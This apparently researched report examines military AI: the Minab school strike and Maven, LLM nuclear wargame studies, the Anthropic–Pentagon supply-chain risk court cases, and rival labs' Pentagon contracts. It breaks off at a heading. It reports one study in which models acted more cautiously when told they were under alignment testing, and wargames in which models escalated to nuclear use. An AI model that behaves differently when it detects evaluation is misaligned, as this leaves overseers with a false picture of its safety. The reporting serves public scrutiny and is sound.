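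Most likely, an old record caused the error and misplaced trust in Maven removed one chance to catch it. That explanation relies heavily on anonymous officials, and much of the later coverage adds little independent confirmation because it repeats Bloomberg's interviews. The Pentagon's own report could settle some of these points, but it was still unpublished in late October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the November elections.

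Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the greater danger is AI amplifying existing failures in military intelligence, and that asking whether AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow. Minab fits that argument fairly well, because an outdated record becomes dangerous when a force works through the target list faster than people can check it. However, the hurry in this case came from the administration's war plan, and nothing in the officials' account connects it to competition between AI labs.

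### Experiments with simulated wars

Researchers outside the military cannot test Maven, so most of them put commercial models in charge of imaginary countries. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one and disclosed the accident only to that side.

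| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. The finding that the models did not give ground is firmer, since in 329 turns of play none of them picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. When one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

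GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Even so, an evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it cautious, and military operations usually have deadlines.

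This kind of experiment began with a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a 2025 follow-up found similar escalation in 12 newer models. In a test described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they played the United States. Such differences between models add to the risk of switching models in Maven.

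Another experiment casts doubt on safety tests. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each prompt gave high or low values for five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model judged all 32 combinations 10 times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with an added sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

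The extra sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. The largest drop, from 26.8 to almost zero, was for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Google supplied to GenAI.mil in April. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because all of them gave more weight to civilian deaths.

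The result is a problem for the Pentagon's evaluators, who also rely on test prompts. If a model can detect a test, its answers may look safer than those it would give in use. Chupilkin does not claim that any model was being deceptive.

### Why the simulations may mislead

Payne's and Chupilkin's experiments are weak evidence about Maven because both have the model play a head of state, whereas in Maven, Claude answered questions for officers who could ignore it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) is closer to military work because it examines legal risk and civilian harm in plausible future conflicts, but its models also act as decision-makers.

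Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people would have been more careful in the same position. But in a 2024 study that Payne cites, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. A model may also treat a fictional crisis as a story and choose dramatic moves that it would not recommend to a real officer. Chupilkin's result suggests that a model can instead act more cautiously than it would in real use when it detects that it is in a safety test. The military mostly uses Claude Gov, not the commercial models in these experiments.

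The experiments also test for the wrong failure, a model favouring escalation. The Minab strike didn't require that, because the problem was a building's outdated record. A more relevant test would put outdated records into a copy of the targeting database, have officers work through it at wartime speed, and count how many of the bad entries they approved. None of the experiments above measures that kind of overreliance.

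The closest public figures are for Maven's computer vision. Air Force Times reports that in 2024 data, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions its accuracy fell below 30%. The system has probably improved since then, and analysts are supposed to check its labels. But at the accuracy in the 2024 data, a commander who cut the time for those checks would have let many errors through.

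### The case that AI reduces harm

Supporters of Maven argue that it gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS claims in an explainer that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". CSIS's best evidence comes from Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting team of more than 2,000.

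That comparison shows a huge saving in labour, but not that the smaller team made fewer mistakes or harmed fewer civilians. The smaller team could even be riskier, because 20 people include fewer who might recognise a school. More strikes could also outweigh a lower error rate. A force that hits ten times as many targets in a day has to cut its error rate by 90% just to keep the daily number of mistakes the same. Supporters could reply that a faster campaign ends sooner and needs no more strikes in total. The Iran campaign offers little evidence for this, since American forces were still hitting 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

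The better argument for AI comes from Minab itself. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but the information was lost between two systems. Maven is meant to join up scattered information, and software that connected those systems could have warned planners before the strike. According to Hindustan Times' summary of Bloomberg's reporting, Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to remove it. If the tools work, they could save lives with little loss of speed. There is no public evidence yet of how many errors they catch, and staff who trust them too much could repeat the mistake that officials described at CENTCOM.

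Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, takes a position between the two sides. He told the Post that giving the model current and accurate data had always been the hardest part, and that checks have to keep up as a war speeds up. On this view, AI can help protect civilians, but only if the military uses some of the time it saves for checking.

### Whether use ran ahead of the evidence

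The Pentagon used these tools without published evidence that they were reliable. Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, before the 2025 and 2026 experiments, which do not cover the work it did there. There appear to be no public figures on how often Maven and Claude together gave officers wrong information before or during the war. Officials may have had better evidence from their own unpublished tests of Claude. But people at CENTCOM expected Maven to catch old intelligence, which suggests that the results of any such tests did not reach everyone who relied on the system.

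Demand from the military and the administration explains this gap better than competition between labs does. The military wanted faster targeting, and in February 2026 the administration insisted on a massive first assault. Claude was the only frontier model on classified networks when the war began, so no rival was pushing Anthropic to deliver sooner. Hegseth's January order does not explain the gap either, since Claude had by then been in Maven for more than a year.

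The Pentagon committed itself further to Maven before investigators had finished their work on the Minab strike. Feinberg signed the order to make Maven a permanent programme on March 9, nine days after the strike. The Pentagon's next budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system for managing strikes.

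## Anthropic's refusal and the supply-chain risk designation

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without a human decision. On February 27, 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts. Two courts have since reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon could designate the company.

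The August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the dispute, drawing on emails and sworn statements from both sides.

### From talks to an ultimatum

The talks began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of Claude on GenAI.mil for itself and its contractors. From December 4, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael over the two limits that Anthropic would not drop, exchanging draft contract language with him until early March.

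Both sides were more polite in their emails than in public. In January Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" its expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In public, Amodei published an essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, while Hegseth said he would not use models that prevented the military from fighting wars.

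Amodei and Hegseth met on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that none of his many other vendors had raised such concerns, and that no vendor would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The 1950 act lets the president direct private companies' production for national defence.

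The two threats make more sense as bargaining than as an assessment of risk. They conflict as an assessment, since one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is essential. But carrying out either would have hurt Anthropic, and Hegseth could drop both once he had the contract he wanted.

Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even work unrelated to defence. Both men allowed the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, but civilian agencies moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and State Department staff received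 instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP".

Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on the next working day, Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on March 3. Anthropic received the notices on March 4. That morning, Michael sent Amodei what seems to have been a new draft of the contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, adding that he was running out of time.

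That email is awkward for the Pentagon because Michael's memo had described Anthropic as a "hostile party" two days earlier. Continuing to negotiate could still make sense if a contract without the limits would have removed the danger. But the government's own lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, in which case a signed deal would not have solved the problem.

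### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had a different argument for each limit. It objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly because of reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given how grave a mistake could be. A lab is well placed to judge that because it has seen its models fail in training and testing. The warning is also more credible because Anthropic was arguing against a sale it could easily have made.

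However, the argument weakens as models improve. If a later version of Claude became reliable enough, the reason for the limit would disappear, and the Pentagon could fairly ask why Anthropic should decide when that had happened instead of the Pentagon's own testers. But Hegseth had cut most of the civilian staff of the Pentagon's independent test office the year before, which weakened the case for relying on those testers.

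Amodei objected to mass surveillance mainly on the grounds that AI makes possible new kinds of domestic surveillance that current laws do not cover. For example, an agency might lawfully read public posts and buy commercial records of people's movements. Human analysts could study only a few people this way, but a model could combine the same material into a profile of almost everyone, perhaps legally. If so, an "all lawful uses" clause would permit it. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

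Better models strengthen this second argument because they make surveillance cheaper. But it concerns what the law should forbid, so Congress is the natural place to make it. Anthropic answered that a company need not sell a product for every purpose the law allows. In its appeal (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026), the company accepted that the Pentagon could choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, but objected to the use of a national security law against a supplier that had said no.

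### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon mainly argued that authority over military operations should rest with officers, who answer to an elected president and to laws that Congress writes, rather than with executives, who answer to a company's owners. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that control of military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Suppliers could also set different limits on lawful operations, leaving commanders to work out which software they may use for which task.

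Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, his objection was a good one, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer. Lin interpreted the episode as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

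Officials also feared that Claude might refuse a task in combat. A refusal during an operation could cost lives, even if the model's training served a good purpose. But Lin's ruling describes refusals only by the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. There is no public example of Claude Gov refusing a task during a military operation.

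The Pentagon's distrust deepened when, by Michael's account, an Anthropic executive questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the capture of Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). It is unclear whether the executive was worried about the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to what Claude had done.

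These worries mattered more because Claude was then the only frontier model on classified networks, so the Pentagon had no approved replacement if it fell out with Anthropic. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) sets out the most persuasive version of the Pentagon's case. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces real uncertainty when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it. This argument does not require suspecting the supplier of sabotage.

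The argument gives the Pentagon good reason to use several suppliers and reject contracts whose limits it finds unworkable. It is a much weaker reason for declaring a supplier a national security risk, since the Pentagon could have let the contract end and accepted Amodei's offer to help it switch suppliers.

### Two laws with different tests

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk twice because Congress has passed two laws on such risks. Each law has its own route to court, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains, so Anthropic had to sue in both San Francisco and Washington. It filed both suits on March 9.

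| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology across the federal government |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
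| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Ruling for Anthropic, August 27 | Ruling for the Pentagon, September 25 |

The San Francisco case also covered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic. Neither law authorises a ban as broad as Hegseth's, and the government eventually conceded that the ban had no statutory basis.

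### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin blocked the government's actions on March 26, less than a month after Trump's post. The administration then removed the risk label in that case and let civilian agencies use Claude again, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, though she rejected its argument that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

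Lin held that Congress meant section 3252 to cover covert acts such as hacking or planting malicious code, and that openly refusing a contract term is not such an act. By August the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. It also accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, so the remaining difference between Anthropic and its rivals was the Pentagon's stated distrust of Anthropic.

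The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law and its own rules require. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his letters did not discuss any. The under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it instead while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin's constitutional findings were more serious. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. Michael had written that the risk grew partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing also supports her conclusion. The Pentagon had tolerated the two limits for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and a contract, and the records do not mention a supply-chain risk before the dispute reached the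 news. Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process, because it gave the company no chance to answer the allegations before acting on them.

None of this obliged the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin left it free to end contracts and choose other suppliers by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The order did not decide who was right about the law. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court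 told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reconsidered the designation in early June and kept it.

The judges had heard arguments in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box" and reports Judge Gregory Katsas's worry that it might not work as the government wanted. Both concerns apply equally to the models that would replace Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

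Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined him. Their reasoning depends on the meaning of "manipulate", which they took to be "arrange, operate, or control", a definition that does not require bad intent. In their view, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Anthropic had argued that the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the law to hostile acts, but the majority disagreed. Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he focused on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

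The majority then had only to find the Pentagon's fear reasonable. Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", Katsas wrote, so a "critical defense system" that relied on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the opinion cited tasks Claude had refused for government users and the dispute over the operation abroad. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), says the court thought it enough that the company trains the model and could supply altered versions later. Like Lin, the majority did not rely on the idea that Anthropic could access a model already in use.

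This is the weakest step in the argument. Training shapes what Claude refuses, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the Pentagon's usage policy, and the Pentagon tests each new model before accepting it. Evaluators could miss a refusal that later appears in combat, but this risk applies to every lab's models, because every lab trains its models to refuse some requests.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the two rulings are compatible on the wording of the two laws but harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions, and that promptly notifying the company and letting it contest the decision afterwards was enough. Lin saw retaliation in largely the same evidence. Each judge's finding explains part of what happened. The refusal explains why the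 Pentagon wanted to replace Claude, but not why Trump and Hegseth went so much further than ending a contract. Anger at Anthropic's public stance explains that better. The D.C. Circuit did not have to account for the most extreme measures, because those were part of Lin's case.

Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written section 4713 to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not for use against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Her argument about the law's breadth is convincing. If "manipulate" covers any way of arranging how a product works, all software makers manipulate their products, and a supplier's main protection is the judgement of the official who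 wants to exclude it.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked for another hearing, either from the same three judges or from the full D.C. Circuit. Its petition argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also disputes the majority's view that the missing procedures were harmless because a fuller process would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin had refused to assume that about the lapses in her case. Anthropic's objection has some force, since the majority's reasoning would let an official excuse almost any skipped procedure by refusing to change their mind.

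A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Lawyers who advise contractors seem to disagree. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the ruling could let the government use the law against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

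The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. These cases show that such a reversal is possible, but its likelihood also depends on how many similar rulings the full court has let stand.

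The section 4713 designation remains in force until a court or the Pentagon changes it. The Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work. Contractors may still use Claude for other customers, and civilian agencies may buy it.

### What the designation cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would have been a seventh of its annualised revenue in February. The Pentagon's own contract was far smaller, so nearly all of the predicted loss would have come from other customers leaving.

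Some early evidence supported the prediction. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Contractors began looking for ways to drop Claude, and some investors asked about the risk.

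But Lin's March order suspended the broadest measures after 27 days, and the feared collapse did not happen. The D.C. Circuit's April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), cited Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers were unaffected, and signs that the dispute had helped the company financially. The government later pointed to Anthropic's rising revenue and valuation. The company listed on the stock market in November, two months after the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, so investors bought shares knowing that the Pentagon had excluded it.

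Lin gave the growth figures little weight because her own injunction had protected the company. She was right that they cannot show what the full ban would have done, but they do suggest that Anthropic could withstand the narrower exclusion that remained. Nobody knows how much faster the company would have grown without the dispute, or how much business it gained from people who admired its stand. The listing reflects expectations about all of Anthropic's business, most of which has no connection with the Pentagon.

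A smaller lab might not have survived the same treatment. Anthropic could absorb the loss of a contract worth less than 1% of its revenue and pay lawyers to fight in two courts at once. A start-up that depended on defence work would have had a much harder choice and could have run out of money during the 27 days or the months of litigation that followed.

### Whether the refusal made military AI safer

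Anthropic kept the two limits it valued most despite the penalty, which is evidence that competition does not always force a lab to give way. But the Pentagon's pressure had already led the company to give up most of its other restrictions during the talks.

The refusal had less effect on what the military could do. Lin's ruling does not identify any surveillance programme or autonomous weapon for which the Pentagon wanted Claude, so it is unclear whether the limits prevented anything. Anthropic also could not have detected a violation. The Pentagon had another supplier, because OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. By October, according to a Pentagon official, the military had stopped using Claude. One lab's refusal prevents a dangerous use only if every other supplier also refuses or has no model that can do the job.

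Replacing Claude still took the Pentagon more than seven months, including a war in which officers continued to rely on it. The delay came from having a single supplier. Hegseth has since brought in several others, which will make a lab easier to replace and give the next one to refuse less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

Competition explains only part of the episode. Hegseth used the existence of rivals as leverage on February 24, but rivals had no part in the decision to impose a government-wide ban, which was more likely political. The government's later conduct also suggests that its fear of Anthropic was limited. By April the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly deploying Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking abilities.

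Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing about permitted uses, so the case does not show that the Pentagon's demands led any lab to test less before releasing a model. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still affect safety work, because the court treated trained refusals, which stay with a model wherever it runs, as a possible ground for exclusion. A lab that wants Pentagon business now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its military models, or to say less publicly about the ones it keeps.

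Other people in the industry saw the danger. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and one, Thayer's, supported the Pentagon. One of the fifteen came from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity while their companies competed for the work Anthropic had lost.

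## What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Anthropic's three main rivals all accepted the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic refused. xAI announced no conditions. OpenAI kept control of the technical safeguards around its models, while Google got only a statement of how the Pentagon "should" use Gemini. Most of the contract text is still secret, so the evidence consists largely of quoted fragments and the companies' own descriptions.

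### The unclassified agreements

The clause first appeared in the agreements for GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Google and xAI accepted it and removed some of the restrictions built into their models. OpenAI accepted it in February 2026, after deliberating for months about whether its staff would tolerate the deal, but supplied the same ChatGPT that the public uses. Although the contract allowed any lawful request, the chatbot could still refuse some.

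Other reports describe OpenAI's concession as larger. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, Reuters found that OpenAI had lifted many of its usual restrictions but kept some safeguards. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that all three labs had lifted their "ordinary safeguards". Reuters may have meant restrictions in the usage policy, which would fit Albergotti's account, but the Axios report is harder to reconcile with that account.

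The clause mattered little for this kind of work. One source told Axios that staff would use the tools to make PowerPoint slides, not to develop autonomous weapons. But it gave the Pentagon a precedent. On February 10, the day after OpenAI announced its deal, Emil Michael told technology executives at the White House that he wanted their models at every classification level.

Albergotti also found direct evidence of competitive pressure. Some OpenAI employees thought the company should supply the military so that xAI's Grok would not gain an advantage, according to one person familiar with the discussions. The source is anonymous and was describing staff, not the executives who made the decision. The employees may have feared losing business or thought that a military relying on Grok would be less safe.

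Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the second argument in March. According to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*, he told staff that another lab, which he suggested could be xAI, might tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". The argument is that a cautious lab should stay involved because a careless one would replace it. This may be right, but it could justify almost any concession, since a lab can nearly always point to a rival that would concede more.

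### xAI and the concerns about Grok

xAI was the first of the three to sign for classified work. By February 19 it had told the Pentagon that it accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, and four days later an official confirmed a signed agreement to Axios, for *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). There is little sign that xAI gave up a limit it valued. Elon Musk, who controls the company, had attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" for their approach to safety. xAI was also the only frontier lab making a full bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI's part in that contest covered only turning spoken commands into digital instructions.

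Grok had a poor safety record by then. It had called itself "MechaHitler" days before the Pentagon announced xAI's first contract in July 2025. In January 2026, when Hegseth said the Pentagon would add Grok to GenAI.mil, regulators in several countries were investigating Grok for producing sexualised images of real people without their consent.

These failures suggest that xAI released features without enough testing or was slow to fix them, though they do not show how well Grok summarises an intelligence report. xAI's testing and fixes matter more under a contract with no usage limits, because the remaining protection comes from the model's training and the Pentagon's own checks.

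Officials did not regard Grok as a full replacement for Claude in February, so they still needed OpenAI or Google.

### OpenAI's week of negotiations

The Pentagon used its quarrel with Anthropic to pressure the other three labs. One participant, apparently an official, acknowledged to Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with them. The Pentagon then contacted OpenAI "with a new sense of urgency", but on February 23 a source said the two sides were "not close" to a deal.

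On the evening of February 26, Altman told staff in a memo that he shared Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons but still wanted an agreement for classified work (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). The next afternoon, just after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, Altman told a staff meeting that a deal was emerging. He announced it a few hours later (Goldman, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, 2026).

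The talks had gone from "not close" to finished in four days. OpenAI says it had stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready, and that it had been working hard on them since. Even if true, this does not explain why the deal came together on the day Anthropic lost its place. Altman said he wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the labs. He also admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed" (Fortune, 2026), and later that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

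The hurry affected the contract more than the technology. OpenAI had to strengthen the contract's wording within days, but signing did not put an untested model into use that night, and OpenAI could keep working on its safeguards before deployment.

### OpenAI's wording and Anthropic's limits

OpenAI published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and said the contract had "more guardrails than any previous agreement", including Anthropic's. The table compares the published parts with the limits that Amodei (2026) set out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

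| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where the law allows it | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; from March 2, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No weapons that select and attack targets without a human, because today's models are too unreliable | No independent control of autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
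| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate limit | No taking over decisions that need human approval under the same rules |
| Filters and monitoring | The government controls them for Claude Gov | OpenAI controls them and supplies the model only through the cloud |

OpenAI's first surveillance clause was much weaker than Anthropic's limit. It banned "unconstrained monitoring" only "as consistent with" existing legal authorities, but Anthropic was mainly worried about surveillance that those authorities permit. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, wrongly said the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercial data about Americans at scale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cites a declassified intelligence report on purchases of such data, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's past warrantless use of Americans' location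 records.

The March 2 amendment closed part of this gap. It rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. It is broader than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it covers surveillance of a single person as well as mass surveillance. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using its services.

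Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". An agency that monitors foreigners also collects messages from the Americans they talk to, which officials call incidental collection and consider lawful. The agency could say it never intended to monitor those Americans. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept that the Pentagon might not count compiling dossiers on citizens as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his point about the undefined term is sound.

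The weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's limit, and the amendment did not change it. The clause forbids autonomous use only where another rule already requires human control. The standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, noted in a letter to Hegseth that no law bans such weapons. The clause therefore adds little to what the Pentagon had already prohibited for itself.

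OpenAI replies that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen its terms. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing cites the directive by date, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without specifying a version. The testing sentence also repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous checks in realistic conditions, which might give OpenAI grounds to object if the Pentagon waived them.

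OpenAI relies more on technology than on contract wording to prevent forbidden uses. It keeps its model in data centres because it believes a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. It also runs classifiers, which screen requests and answers for forbidden uses, and has security-cleared staff help oversee the system. Altman told employees that the government would not force the model to do a task it refused.

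If these safeguards work as described, they correct a weakness in Anthropic's arrangement, since Anthropic could not see how officers used Claude Gov. But a model in a data centre can still recommend targets, and it could in principle send instructions to a weapon with a data link. Outsiders also cannot check how much OpenAI's staff see, because the government blacked out the contract's section on oversight. Another clause, in the documents obtained by The Intercept, lets OpenAI's engineers work inside combatant commands, so some of the company's people in the loop will be there to help troops use the system.

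Technical control also doesn't give OpenAI a say in military operations. Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Altman told staff "You don't get to weigh in on that" about whether particular military strikes were right. The arrangement also depends on the Pentagon continuing to tolerate it. In September the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's ability to enforce limits through training as a reason to exclude the company. The same objection could apply to OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safeguards.

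### The protests at OpenAI

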